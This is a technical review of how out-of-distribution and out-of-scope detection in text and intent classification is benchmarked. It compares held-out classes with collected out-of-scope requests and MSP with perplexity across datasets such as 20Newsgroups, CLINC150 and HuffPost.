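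The post and the training texts are the same in both rows. Fei and Liu, and later Shu and colleagues, treated the newsgroup as the class, so a post like this came from an unseen class and the system had to reject it. In 20Newsgroups-6S the classifier sorts posts by subject, so it would be right to accept the post, but the test counts acceptance as a detection failure. Holding out a whole subject, as in PnPOOD, removes the ambiguity because the shift is semantic at both the newsgroup and subject levels.

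#### What the scores can and cannot settle

The table compares AUROC for RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model used as the classifier, in three forms: a single model, an average of several ordinary models, and kFolden. Li and colleagues class the first three datasets as non-semantic.

| Dataset | One model | Average of ordinary models | kFolden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20Newsgroups-6S | 57.4 | 58.0 | 58.4 |
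| AGNews-EXT: news in the same four categories from a larger collection | 52.8 | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| Yahoo-AGNews-five: questions and answers known, news on similar subjects new | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.6 |
| Reuters: seven topics known, three held out | 67.4 | 69.3 | 69.7 |
| AGNews-FL: four other categories of news held out | 65.5 | 65.8 | 66.3 |
| AGNews-FM: four more distinct categories held out | 82.5 | 82.9 | 83.6 |

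On 20Newsgroups-6S, the detectors did only a little better than guessing. Two older kinds of neural network that do not use pre-trained language models scored 50%. They may have missed the novelty, or correctly recognised posts about PCs as posts about computers. The published comparison doesn't show which, because it reports accuracy only for known posts and not how often the classifier gave the new posts the right subject.

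The label given to a shift, such as "non-semantic", is a poor predictor of how hard the shift is to detect. Scores on the three non-semantic datasets range from 53% to 85%. The highest is for Yahoo-AGNews-five, where the known texts are posts from a question-and-answer site and the new ones are news articles. The two differ greatly in style, so a detector can tell them apart without detecting any change of subject.

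kFolden itself adds little to an average of ordinary models, between nothing and 0.8 points on these datasets. Its lead over a single model is larger, up to 2.3 points, but much of that comes from averaging. Li and colleagues also used out-of-distribution validation data to choose a setting for one of the scoring methods they combined with kFolden, which gives that method information a new system may not have.

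Some of the figures for 20Newsgroups-6S contradict each other. Li and colleagues combined a single RoBERTa model with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a document lies from the nearest class centre, allowing for the spread of the data. They report that when this detector correctly identifies 95% of one group of documents, it correctly identifies 61.98% of the other. Any ROC curve through that point has an area of at least 0.95 × 61.98%, or 58.9%, but the reported AUROC is 58.2%. For kFolden with the same distance, the minimum is 60.3% and the reported AUROC is 60.0%. These discrepancies are small, but the differences between the methods are also small, so the ranking on this dataset is not reliable.

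#### How much is held out

Holding out whole subjects often leaves few known classes, and Li and colleagues tested the effect on ten Reuters topics. With nine topics known, RoBERTa wrongly accepted 37% of the held-out documents. This rose to 43% with five known topics and 58% with two. A classifier that only has to separate two topics can rely on a few words, and can probably be confident about a document on a third topic that contains some of them.

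Over the same range, from nine known topics to two, AUPR rose from 80% to 97%. Held-out documents counted as positives and made up a growing share of the test set, so the AUPR expected from random guessing rose too. The higher AUPR therefore doesn't by itself show that detection improved.

These results come from one choice of topics for each number, so they also reflect which topics Li and colleagues happened to hold out.

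### Choosing held-out classes by similarity

Subject labels control only roughly how close the new documents are to the known ones. Several researchers have instead chosen particular classes because they seemed close or distant.

The two AG News tests in kFolden are one such pair. Both use world news, sports, business, and science and technology as the known categories. The closer set of held-out categories is "U.S.", "Europe", "Italia" and "Software and Development". The more distinct set is "Entertainment", "Health", "Top Stories" and "Music Feeds". A single RoBERTa model scored 65.5% with the closer set and 82.5% with the more distinct one. This 17-point gap is about 15 times the gain from replacing the model with kFolden on that second, easier test.

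Li and colleagues expected this result because the labels in the second set have more distinct meanings, but they were judging the label names rather than measuring the articles. "Top Stories" could presumably include world news, business or sport, much as misc.forsale includes advertisements for computers. The higher score may partly reflect other differences, such as the length or format of the articles in each feed.

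#### Removing the middle of a scale

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Probabilistic Novelty Detection in Text Classification*, Van Landeghem, Blaschko and colleagues (2020) wanted a test with coherent new classes close to the training data. In the business application they had in mind, a customer asks to insure a hobby drone, a request close to the known ones, and an automatic system replies with a contract for car insurance.

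They removed one class from each of three datasets. They removed the neutral tweets from a set labelled negative, neutral or positive, and the reviews rated 5 from a set of film reviews rated 1 to 10. In both datasets, the removed class lies between known neighbours, and they expected the classifier to assign its documents to those neighbours. By contrast, they removed "Acquisitions" from 48 topics of Reuters news partly because it was very distinct from the rest, since 94% of its documents had no other topic label.

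They scored documents by entropy,

H = −Σ p_k log p_k,

which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes. Unlike MSP, it uses all the probabilities. They then calculated the correlation between each score and whether a document was known or new. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 would mean perfect separation with identical scores within each group. The table gives absolute values, so a higher figure means better detection.

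| Removed class | Entropy | MSP | Accuracy with all classes known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral tweets | 0.16 | 0.14 | 57% |
| Film reviews rated 5 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 41% |
| News about acquisitions | 0.64 | 0.61 | 93% |

These correlations are hard to compare with AUROC because they depend on the proportion of new documents. As a rough guide, if half the documents were new and the scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, a correlation of 0.16 would correspond to an AUROC of about 59%, and 0.64 to about 88%.

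Closeness explains only part of this difference. A classifier trained on all ten ratings gave its top class an average probability of only 34%, compared with 90% for the Reuters classifier. The ratings classifier's confidence on known film reviews is already so low that it has little room to fall on new ones. The two sentiment tests therefore combine a nearby new class with known classes that are hard to tell apart, as would a test on the five computer newsgroups.

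The choice of held-out class also affected how useful different techniques appeared. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised the correlation for entropy from 0.34 to 0.64 on Reuters. The gains were smaller when sentiment classes were held out, from 0.11 to 0.16 on the tweets and from 0.13 to 0.16 on the film reviews.

The basic measure of variation between repeated predictions with dropout left on detected almost no novelty, whether the removed class was close or distant. Its correlations on the three datasets were 0.07, 0.01 and 0.00. Earlier researchers had expected this kind of variation to be the clearest sign of novelty.

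#### Letting a language model choose

*Text Meets Topology* used a language model to choose which classes to hold out. The prompt gave the class names, with descriptions where available, and asked for a fixed number of classes that were either similar to some of the remaining ones or as different from them as possible. The data are networks of linked documents, and the classifiers use the links as well as the text, so the results may not carry over to separate newsgroup posts.

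The table gives AUROC for three of the networks, averaged over three runs. Cora and Citeseer contain computer science papers linked by citations, and WikiCS contains linked Wikipedia articles. TNT-OOD, the detector the researchers propose, combines the text of each document with its links. The two sets have opposite names in the paper's results and in its list of held-out classes, so the table shows both.

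| Network | Held-out class numbers | Name in the results | Name in the class list | MSP | TNT-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1, 3, 4 | Dissimilar | Similar | 86.8 | 91.6 |
| Cora | 2, 5, 6 | Similar | Dissimilar | 78.4 | 83.7 |
| Citeseer | 2, 3, 4 | Dissimilar | Similar | 79.9 | 75.2 |
| Citeseer | 0, 1, 5 | Similar | Dissimilar | 78.9 | 83.3 |
| WikiCS | 0, 1, 8, 9 | Dissimilar | Similar | 73.0 | 86.4 |
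| WikiCS | 2, 3, 4, 6 | Similar | Dissimilar | 78.3 | 85.5 |

For MSP, the two sets differ by 8 points on Cora, 1 on Citeseer and 5 on WikiCS. We expect similar classes to be harder to detect. Of Cora and WikiCS, this holds only on Cora if the names in the results are correct, and only on WikiCS if the names in the class list are correct. Either way, similarity according to the language model fails to predict the difficulty for MSP on at least one of the two datasets.

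One possible reason is that the language model's judgments were based on the class names and descriptions, while the classifier uses the documents and links. Two subjects with unrelated names can share vocabulary, as electronics and computer hardware do. Another possible reason is that changing the held-out classes also changes the known classes. On Citeseer, accuracy on the known classes was 78% with one set held out and 87% with the other.

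The ranking on Citeseer also changed with the held-out classes, and this doesn't depend on the class names. MSP was 5 points ahead of TNT-OOD with classes 2, 3 and 4 held out, but 4 points behind with classes 0, 1 and 5 held out. Three runs are too few to be sure of the exact gaps, but an experimenter who had tried only the first set would have preferred MSP, the simpler method.

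## Held-out intents against collected out-of-scope requests

Many tests of out-of-distribution detection use short requests to a digital assistant instead of newsgroup posts. In intent classification, a system assigns each request to one of a fixed list of purposes, called intents, so the assistant can act on it. For example, a request to move 100 dollars from savings to checking has the intent "transfer". Most users don't know the list, so they also ask for things the assistant can't do. Costache and colleagues describe a chatbot that recognizes the intents "book flight" and "check weather" and then receives a request to play music.

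Experimenters can obtain out-of-scope requests by holding some intents in a labelled dataset out of training, or by asking people to write requests that fit none of the intents. The same classifier can score much better on one kind than on the other.

### The newsgroup protocol on requests

Lin and Xu (2019), in *Deep Unknown Intent Detection with Margin Loss*, took the practice of training on 25%, 50% or 75% of the classes from the newsgroup studies and applied it to two sets of requests. SNIPS has seven intents from different parts of a voice assistant's work, in equal numbers. ATIS has 18 intents, all about air travel, in very unequal numbers. A single intent, "flight", accounts for about 71% of its test requests, as Rodrigues and Vas (2026) note in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*

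Lin and Xu trained a network to group the requests of each known intent into a tight cluster. They then used the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a request with the density around its nearest neighbours, to flag requests in much sparser areas than their neighbours. The table compares their F1 scores, in percent, with those of MSP and DOC.

| Dataset | Known intents | MSP, threshold 0.5 | DOC | Lin and Xu's method |
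|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS | 25% | 0.0 | 72.5 | 79.2 |
| | 50% | 6.2 | 67.9 | 84.1 |
| | 75% | 8.3 | 63.9 | 78.8 |
| ATIS | 25% | 8.1 | 61.6 | 69.6 |
| | 50% | 15.3 | 62.8 | 63.4 |
| | 75% | 17.2 | 37.7 | 39.6 |

Lin and Xu label these scores macro-F1, but each seems to be the F1 for held-out requests alone, since an average that included the known intents could hardly be 0.

MSP scores zero because only a quarter of the seven intents, meaning one or two, are known. With two known intents, the larger probability is at least 50%, and with one it is always 100%, so a threshold of 0.5 never flags anything. When Lin and Xu gave a softmax network DOC's fitted thresholds instead, it scored 73%.

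A system that flagged every request would have beaten all the methods on that test. If two of the seven intents are known, five sevenths of the test requests are held out, and flagging everything gives an F1 of 83%. If only one is known, the F1 rises to 92%.

On ATIS, scores fell sharply when 75% of the intents were known. Lin and Xu attribute this to the similarity of the intents, which include both "flight" and "flight number", so that held-out requests easily overlap with known ones. Their sampling may also have contributed. Larger intents were more likely to be chosen as known, so at 75% the held-out intents were few and mostly small. A detector that catches 80% of held-out requests and wrongly flags 5% of known ones would have an F1 of 83% if held-out requests made up 30% of the test set, but 47% if they made up 3%, because false alarms would then outnumber correct flags.

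Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020), in *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*, extended the protocol to BANKING77 (13,083 bank customer queries in 77 intents) and StackOverflow (20,000 technical question titles in 20 classes). Their method, ADB, encloses each known class in a ball, as Fei and Liu's did. It places the balls in BERT's representation space and learns each radius, widening the ball when a training request falls outside it and shrinking it when one falls inside.

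The next table shows the F1 for held-out requests, in percent. The "flag everything" column follows from the share of held-out requests in the test set.

| Dataset | Known classes | Flag everything | MSP | DOC | ADB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 25% | 86 | 41 | 61 | 85 |
| BANKING77 | 75% | 40 | 39 | 51 | 66 |
| StackOverflow | 25% | 86 | 13 | 41 | 91 |
| StackOverflow | 75% | 40 | 34 | 17 | 74 |

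When the share of known classes rises from 25% to 75%, ADB's score drops by 17 or 18 points, but the score for flagging everything drops by 46, so ADB's lower scores at 75% are more impressive. The ranking of the two older methods on StackOverflow also depends on this share, with DOC 28 points ahead of MSP at 25% and 17 points behind at 75%.

The network underneath a detector also affects the results. On 20 Newsgroups with a quarter of the classes known, DOC beat OpenMax by 47 points of macro-F1. When Zhang, Xu and Lin ran both on BERT, again with OpenMax's default settings, DOC led by only 4 points on BANKING77 and 2 on StackOverflow.

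Researchers still use this protocol. *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the balls with ellipsoids, keeps the same three percentages and averages results over five random seeds. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) also tests on BANKING77 and StackOverflow, along with CLINC150.

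### CLINC150 and its collected requests

Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, created CLINC150 partly because they distrusted held-out classes. They objected that such classes are few, coherent and substantially different from the known ones, whereas people who only partly know what a system can do ask for all sorts of things. CLINC150 has 22,500 requests for 150 intents, 15 in each of ten domains such as banking, travel and cooking, plus 1,200 requests that fit none of the intents.

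Crowd workers wrote all the requests, at 20 cents a task. Some of the out-of-scope requests came from workers who were asked for a particular intent but mistakenly wrote something that matched no intent on the list. For the others, Larson and colleagues gave workers prompts on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, and kept at most four requests per prompt for variety. Only about 69% of the requests written to these prompts were out-of-scope, and checking them took expert knowledge of all 150 intents. Out-of-scope requests include "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom".

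Each intent has 100 training, 20 validation and 30 test requests, while the out-of-scope requests are divided into 100, 100 and 1,000 respectively. Larson and colleagues kept each worker's in-scope requests in only one of these sets, so a classifier can't recognise a test request from its author's writing habits, as it can with newsgroup posts.

The methods tested for rejecting requests included a threshold on the classifier's top probability and an extra class trained on out-of-scope examples. The table gives some of the results in percent.

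| Classifier | How it rejects | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Threshold | 88.2 | 18.0 |
| BERT | Threshold | 96.2 | 52.3 |
| BERT | Extra class, 100 examples | 96.9 | 40.3 |
| BERT | Extra class, 250 examples | 96.7 | 59.2 |
| Rasa, a chatbot platform | Extra class, 250 examples | 90.9 | 66.0 |

BERT classified nearly all the in-scope requests correctly but accepted about half of the out-of-scope ones. Larson and colleagues conclude that the classifiers struggle with out-of-scope requests. They chose the threshold with the best overall score on the validation data, which probably explains part of the low recall. The validation data contain 3,000 in-scope requests and only 100 out-of-scope ones. If the score was plain accuracy, misclassifying another 1% of the in-scope requests would lower it as much as missing another 30% of the out-of-scope ones, so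 the best threshold would be one that rarely rejects anything. Out-of-scope requests make up 18% of the test data, compared with 3% of the validation data.

Later studies often mix the two kinds of unfamiliar request. Zhang, Xu and Lin's CLINC150 test set has 5,700 requests, equal to the 4,500 in-scope test requests plus all 1,200 collected ones, so they apparently put the collected requests and those from held-out intents into one "open" class. Collected requests would then make up about a quarter of that class when 25% of the intents are known, and about half when 75% are known. ADB's F1 for the open class fell from 92% to 84% between these settings, but the two kinds of request may have contributed very differently to the fall.

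### The two kinds side by side

Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, scored held-out intents and collected out-of-scope requests separately. They held out five of the 15 intents in CLINC150's banking domain, deliberately choosing ones that resembled some of the ten known intents, and did the same with the credit card domain. They also held out 27 of BANKING77's 77 intents at random. In all three cases, the collected requests came from CLINC150.

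To check that the collected requests lay outside these domains, they read 100 of them. Four were about banking and none were about credit cards. Larson and colleagues had described their requests as often similar in topic to the in-scope ones. Both descriptions can be right because CLINC150 covers ten domains. For example, a request to create a contact is similar to a request to send a text message, which the full assistant can handle, but it is unrelated to banking.

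The classifiers had only five or ten training requests per intent. Zhang and colleagues used MSP and chose the threshold that maximized the sum of in-scope accuracy and out-of-scope recall on development data, which included out-of-scope requests. RoBERTa generally did best of the five models they tried, and the table shows its results, in percent, with five training requests per intent.

| Known intents | Unfamiliar requests | In-scope accuracy | Recall | Precision |
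|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, 10 | Held-out intents | 83.8 | 78.4 | 78.6 |
| | Collected | 83.8 | 97.0 | 92.9 |
| Credit cards, 10 | Held-out intents | 64.5 | 86.8 | 63.3 |
| | Collected | 81.2 | 96.7 | 91.4 |
| BANKING77, 50 | Held-out intents | 43.0 | 83.1 | 46.3 |
| | Collected | 62.1 | 93.9 | 68.7 |

Recall was 10 to 19 points lower for held-out intents than for collected out-of-scope requests. For credit cards and BANKING77, this understates the difference, because at the threshold that worked best for held-out intents, the model also rejected or misclassified many more known requests. The sum of recall and in-scope accuracy, which gives a fairer comparison, was 19 points lower for held-out intents in banking, 27 in credit cards and 30 in BANKING77. With ten training requests per intent, the gaps were 17 to 26 points. Recall alone can also mislead for ELECTRA, another of the models.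 In the five-example banking test, it caught slightly more held-out requests (89%) than collected ones (87%), but its in-scope accuracy was 65% in the held-out test and 76% in the collected one.

The precision figures for banking exaggerate the gap because the test set has 1,000 collected out-of-scope requests but only 350 from held-out intents. It also has 500 in-scope requests, and the reported recall and precision imply that RoBERTa wrongly flagged about 75 of them in each test. With only 350 collected requests, precision on them would have been about 82% instead of 93%, not far above the 79% for held-out intents.

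One pair of intents shows why the same-domain case is harder. "Bill balance" (how much a customer owes) was known, while "bill due" (when to pay) was held out. One held-out request probably read "i need to know what day i need to pay my water bill". A customer asking how much the water bill is would use much the same words, whereas a question about sports teams would share almost nothing with either request.

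Shared words do not fully explain the error. Zhang and colleagues blanked out the five words the two intents most often shared, including "bill" and "pay". RoBERTa, this time trained on all the available requests, still assigned the water request to "bill balance" with a probability of 0.84. They found this surprising, but the word "water" remained and may have been enough to suggest a household bill.

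The held-out banking and credit card intents were chosen for their similarity to known ones, so randomly chosen intents would probably have been easier to detect in those domains. On BANKING77 the choice was random and the gap was still large, but all the intents in that dataset concern the same bank.

How hard the collected requests are to detect depends on the test setup. BERT with a threshold caught 52% of them in the original study, where 150 intents were known, and 93% when Zhang and colleagues made only ten banking intents known. The second classifier was trained on far less data and had an in-scope accuracy of 75%, compared with 96% for the first. Different threshold rules explain some of the change. The narrower list of intents probably explains much of the rest, because an unfamiliar request has fewer supported subjects to resemble.

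### What each kind of request represents

The people who built the dataset considered each held-out intent a service worth supporting, named it and collected dozens of examples. It therefore represents a plausible service that the assistant doesn't yet offer, requested repeatedly in a recognisable form. Performance on held-out intents is weak evidence of how a detector would handle requests nobody anticipated, or vague ones that no label would fit.

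Collected requests are more scattered than held-out intents, and they reflect how the experimenters solicited them. Workers given topics from Wikipedia will write about those topics, and the limit of four requests per prompt prevents any one subject from becoming common. In actual use, many people may ask for the same missing feature in the same week. The expert check also removed borderline requests, which are presumably the hardest to detect, and left only those that clearly fitted none of the intents.

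### Messages from live chatbots

*HINT3* (Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2020) uses the first messages that users sent to three working chatbots over 15 days. Annotators labelled each message with an intent or as out-of-scope.

| Chatbot | Intents | Test messages | Out-of-scope | Annotator agreement | BERT's in-scope accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattress shop | 21 | 397 | 42% | 75.8% | 73.5% |
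| Fitness supplements | 28 | 991 | 54% | 80.0% | 83.6% |
| Online gaming | 59 | 983 | 72% | 73.4% | 58.5% |

Many of the out-of-scope messages concerned the company's business, like the same-domain requests of Zhang and colleagues. Customers of the supplements shop asked whether a diabetic could take a product. Customers of the mattress shop asked how it could deliver during the Covid lockdown, and all four commercial or open platforms in the study classified this as a question about delivery to a particular postcode. The experts who wrote the training examples had no lockdown intent to include or hold out.

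Other messages were out-of-scope for reasons that neither kind of constructed test covers. The annotators labeled any message that mixed languages or used a non-Latin script out-of-scope, even if the customer wanted something the chatbot could do. Some messages, such as "I need try", were too vague to classify. The annotators disagreed on between a fifth and just over a quarter of messages, often because one intent overlapped with another, so the boundary of the known classes is uncertain.

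BERT's in-scope accuracy was well below the 96% it reached on CLINC150, even though its threshold of 0.1 was so low that it rejected very few messages. It had far less training data than on CLINC150, with 328 to 600 examples per chatbot, written by experts imitating customers. At the best threshold for each system, overall accuracy on the three datasets reached only the low 70s. A system that rejected every message would have scored 72% on the gaming data.

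### Large language models on the same data

A large language model can be tested without training on the known intents, because its instructions can list them. *Beyond the Known* (2024) tells the model to answer with one of the listed intents or with "unknown". In such a test, the known intents are those on the list, so an experimenter can hold one out by deleting it from the list.

Rodrigues and Vas compared Claude Haiku 4.5, used in this way without examples, with a RoBERTa classifier trained on CLINC150. Claude caught 85.6% of the collected out-of-scope requests, while RoBERTa caught 58.1%. RoBERTa was more accurate on in-scope requests (96.0% vs. 89.2%). Their accuracy over the whole test set was nearly the same, at 88.5% for Claude and 89.1% for RoBERTa.

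Some of the difference in recall comes from how readily each system rejects a request. The reported F1 scores imply a precision of about 84% for Claude and 98% for RoBERTa, which means Claude wrongly flagged about 160 of the 4,500 in-scope requests and RoBERTa about 11. RoBERTa learned rejection as an extra class with only 250 of the 15,250 training examples, so it predicts that class less readily. At Claude's false-alarm rate, RoBERTa would have caught more out-of-scope requests than it did, but the study gives no AUROC or other comparison at equal false-alarm rates. The study also tests only one language model, Claude, whose training data may include CLINC150, which has been public since 2019.

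Rodrigues and Vas also divided the 150 intents into two lists of 75. A RoBERTa classifier trained on the first list scored 0% on the second because it could not output the new labels. Claude scored about 94% on each list when its instructions contained that list. This comparison measures how easily a system takes on new intents. They report no test of detection, which would require showing Claude only the first list and giving it requests from the second.

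In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) got weaker results on real traffic with a smaller model. They labelled 6,492 requests from a deployed assistant with 42 intents. In their system, a small classifier handles requests when its uncertainty is low and passes the rest to the language model Llama 3.1-8B, which either picks one of the classifier's top three intents or labels the request out-of-scope.

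They fine-tuned the language model without any real out-of-scope requests. For each training request, they made a second example with three wrong intents as the options and "out-of-scope" as the right answer. kFolden similarly treats a known document as new by leaving its class out of the choices. When every request went to the language model, fine-tuning raised out-of-scope recall from 40% to 70%. Precision stayed at 51%, so about half of the requests flagged as out-of-scope had an intent on the system's list.

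## News categories and reviews: do detectors keep their ranking when the shift changes?

In the request studies, the same classifier detected collected requests more easily than held-out intents. Changing the test can also change which detector does better. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He compared MSP with perplexity, a score taken from a language model, on 14 pairs of datasets. MSP did better on both pairs made by holding out classes. Perplexity did better on 11 of the other 12, in which the source or style of the text changed but the task stayed the same.

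### Perplexity as a detection score

A language model reads a text from left to right and gives a probability to each word in turn. Perplexity summarises these probabilities over a text of T words or word pieces:

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})).

If the model gives every word a probability of 1/50, perplexity is 50. A detector flags texts with high perplexity. Dividing by T matters because the probability of a whole text shrinks with every added word. Arora and colleagues also tried the probability without this division and found it highly sensitive to text length.

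Other researchers use perplexity to estimate how far a text lies from a model's training data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) checked this on the language model OLMo and found that perplexity correlated strongly with how often a statement's word sequences occur in the training data.

Arora and colleagues built their detector by fine-tuning GPT-2 on the known documents, which requires no class labels. They applied MSP to a RoBERTa classifier of about the same size, trained on the same documents with labels.

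### Why the two scores respond to different changes

Arora and colleagues divide the features of a document x into a semantic part s, which is relevant to the label, and a background part b, which is not. In a film review, s would include words of praise and b would include words such as "movie". A semantic shift is a difference between the training and test distributions of s, and a background shift is such a difference for b.

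1. Assume that b is independent of s and of the label y. Then p(x | y) = p(s | y) p(b).
2. By Bayes' rule, an ideal classifier gives label y the probability p(s | y) p(b) p(y) / Σ p(s | y′) p(b) p(y′), where the sum runs over all labels y′.
3. The factor p(b) occurs above the line and in every term below it, so it cancels. The classifier's probabilities, and therefore its MSP, depend only on s.
4. A language model estimates p(x) itself. Since log p(x) = log p(s) + log p(b), perplexity rises when either part becomes less likely.

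Suppose half of all film reviews are positive, and a certain phrase of praise is four times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. A review with this phrase gets a probability of 80% for "positive". If "movie" is replaced with "book", which is 100 times rarer in both positive and negative training reviews, the numerator and denominator both shrink by a factor of 100. The probability stays at 80%, but log p(x) falls by 4.6.

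Responding to both parts makes detection harder when only the subject changes, because most words in a news story have little to do with its category and their probabilities vary widely from story to story. For example, if a new subject lowers log p(s) by 4 on average among stories of equal length, and log p(x) is normally distributed within each group with a standard deviation of 3, AUROC is 83%. With a standard deviation of 10, it is 61%, because ordinary variation in the background hides most of the change.

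The derivation explains why MSP misses a background shift better than it explains why MSP catches a new class, because MSP only compares the known classes with each other. Suppose hockey and medical posts are equally common, and the words of a satellite post are a billion times rarer than usual in hockey posts and a trillion times rarer in medical ones. The ideal classifier still gives hockey a probability of about 99.9%. MSP falls only if the new document fits several known classes about equally well. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues more generally that a classifier trained on known data cannot determine whether a document comes from a different distribution.

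### The two held-out-class pairs

The first pair uses HuffPost news, with the five most frequent categories known and the other 36 held out. The second uses DBpedia, a set of Wikipedia texts, with the first four classes known and the other ten held out. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Known classes | Held-out classes | MSP | Perplexity | Word-based detector trained on both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
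| HuffPost, 5 | 36 | 78.9 | 60.2 | 72.0 |
| DBpedia, 4 | 10 | 88.8 | 75.4 | 99.6 |

The last column is meant as a rough upper limit, since it comes from a classifier with training data that no real detector would have. Arora and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 80% of the test documents, known and held-out together, to tell the two groups apart by the words they contain, ignoring word order. They scored it on the remaining 20%.

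On DBpedia this worked almost perfectly, but on HuffPost it reached only 72.0%, below MSP, so it is not a true upper limit there. The low score suggests that the HuffPost categories overlap and that many held-out stories use much the same words as known ones, though short texts may also be part of the reason. In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) merged similar HuffPost categories before training on seven and holding out ten. MSP still reached only 74.2% on their headlines, which average ten words, so near-duplicate categories are probably not the whole explanation.

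### Twelve pairs with a change of source

For the background shifts, Arora and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a classifier labels reviews as positive or negative. SST-2 contains short extracts from film reviews, IMDB contains full film reviews, and Yelp contains full reviews of businesses. In the second task, a classifier predicts whether one sentence implies another. SNLI, MNLI and RTE contain such sentence pairs from different sources. The last column shows how many points accuracy changed from the known data to the new source.

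| Known data | OOD data | MSP | Perplexity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 66.2 | 97.9 | −1.8 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 57.5 | 98.7 | +0.6 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 82.6 | 96.9 | −6.3 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 67.1 | 77.9 | −0.1 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 85.9 | 98.9 | −9.3 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 61.8 | 86.6 | −5.0 |
| SNLI | RTE | 78.7 | 94.6 | −22.6 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 75.6 | 96.7 | −12.2 |
| RTE | SNLI | 45.1 | 81.2 | +6.9 |
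| RTE | MNLI | 55.5 | 81.4 | +2.2 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 56.1 | 75.7 | −4.4 |
| MNLI | RTE | 76.5 | 68.0 | −8.3 |

Perplexity averages 88% over these pairs and MSP 67%. Perplexity is ahead on every pair except MNLI against RTE. Arora and colleagues concede that the content of the task also changes somewhat in that pair, because RTE has two labels instead of three. The label difference can't fully explain the exception, because SNLI also has three labels and perplexity was 16 points ahead on SNLI against RTE.

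In the second row, perplexity separated Yelp reviews from film reviews almost perfectly, yet the film-review classifier labelled 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 93.8% in its own domain. Flagging the Yelp reviews would therefore have gained nothing, and sending them to a person would have wasted that person's time.

The change in accuracy accounts for much of the variation in MSP's scores. MSP scored between 76% and 86% in the five pairs where accuracy fell by more than 6 points, and between 45% and 67% in the other seven. Perplexity shows no such pattern, scoring from 68% to 99% in the first group and from 76% to 99% in the second. As Arora and colleagues point out, a classifier that handles new text well tends to be confident about it. A low AUROC for MSP can therefore mean that the shift did little harm to the classifier's accuracy. They suggest that when the shift is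 mostly in the background, adapting the classifier may be better than detecting the shift.

In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) defend flagging such texts anyway, arguing that accuracy tends to fall significantly under a background shift and that mistakes are serious where safety is at stake. The table supports the claim about accuracy for sentence pairs when SNLI is the known dataset, with falls of 12 and 23 points, but not for reviews of businesses.

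Text length may also favour perplexity in the review pairs. SST-2 texts are far shorter than those in IMDB or Yelp, and perplexity scored at least 96.9% on the four pairs that include SST-2. On the two pairs of longer reviews, it scored 77.9% and 86.6%. When Arora and colleagues replaced both models with versions about three times as large, perplexity's lead on IMDB against Yelp shrank from 11 points to one. They speculate that the larger classifier keeps some information about background. On HuffPost, the scores barely changed with the larger models, which reached 79.1% for MSP and 61.7% for perplexity.

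### Moving categories out ten at a time

Arora and colleagues varied the size of a shift by starting with the 40 most frequent HuffPost categories as known classes and moving them to the held-out side ten at a time. AUROC for MSP rose as more categories moved, while perplexity was less sensitive to the change. In a companion experiment, they added the same amount of unrelated text, between 25 and 200 words, to the known and OOD film reviews. The text came from Wikipedia for the known reviews and from online comments for the OOD reviews. Detection with perplexity improved as the added text grew, while MSP was less sensitive to it.

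Both results fit the derivation, but the first has another possible cause. With fewer categories to tell apart, the classifier should become more confident about known stories, which would raise AUROC even if its confidence about new ones stayed the same.

Li and colleagues found the opposite trend on Reuters news, where the classifier accepted more held-out documents as the number of known topics fell from nine to two. The two experiments cover different ranges and use different metrics. The Reuters topics are also probably more distinct, so removing some would do less to sharpen the classifier's confidence in the rest.

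### How far two pairs can carry the argument

The evidence that MSP is better at detecting new classes comes from one choice of classes in each of two datasets. Arora and colleagues chose the HuffPost classes by frequency and the DBpedia classes by class number, and they tested no other choices. There are 1,001 ways to choose 4 of 14 DBpedia classes and about 749,000 ways to choose 5 of 41 HuffPost categories. In the AG News tests of Li and colleagues, changing the held-out categories moved one classifier's score by 17 points, while MSP's leads here are 19 and 13 points. Another choice of classes might shift both detectors' scores together and leave the ranking intact, but one choice per dataset is too little evidence to tell.

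MSP's lead on DBpedia also depends on the metric. When detectors must catch 95% of held-out documents, perplexity causes fewer false alarms than MSP, although its AUROC is 13 points lower. The background result has broader support, because Arora and colleagues also paired five genres of MNLI with one another and perplexity did better in all 20 combinations.

The derivation's assumption is a simplification, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge. Style and subject are often related. In the newsgroup data of Baran and colleagues, posts about politics average 407 words, compared with 219 for computers and 224 for sports. Length therefore helps predict the label, so p(b) no longer cancels, and holding out politics changes the typical length of a post as well as its subject. The confidence of actual classifiers also depends on background. If it didn't, MSP should have scored about 50% on a pure background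 shift, but it reached 86% with Yelp as the known data and SST-2 as the new source.

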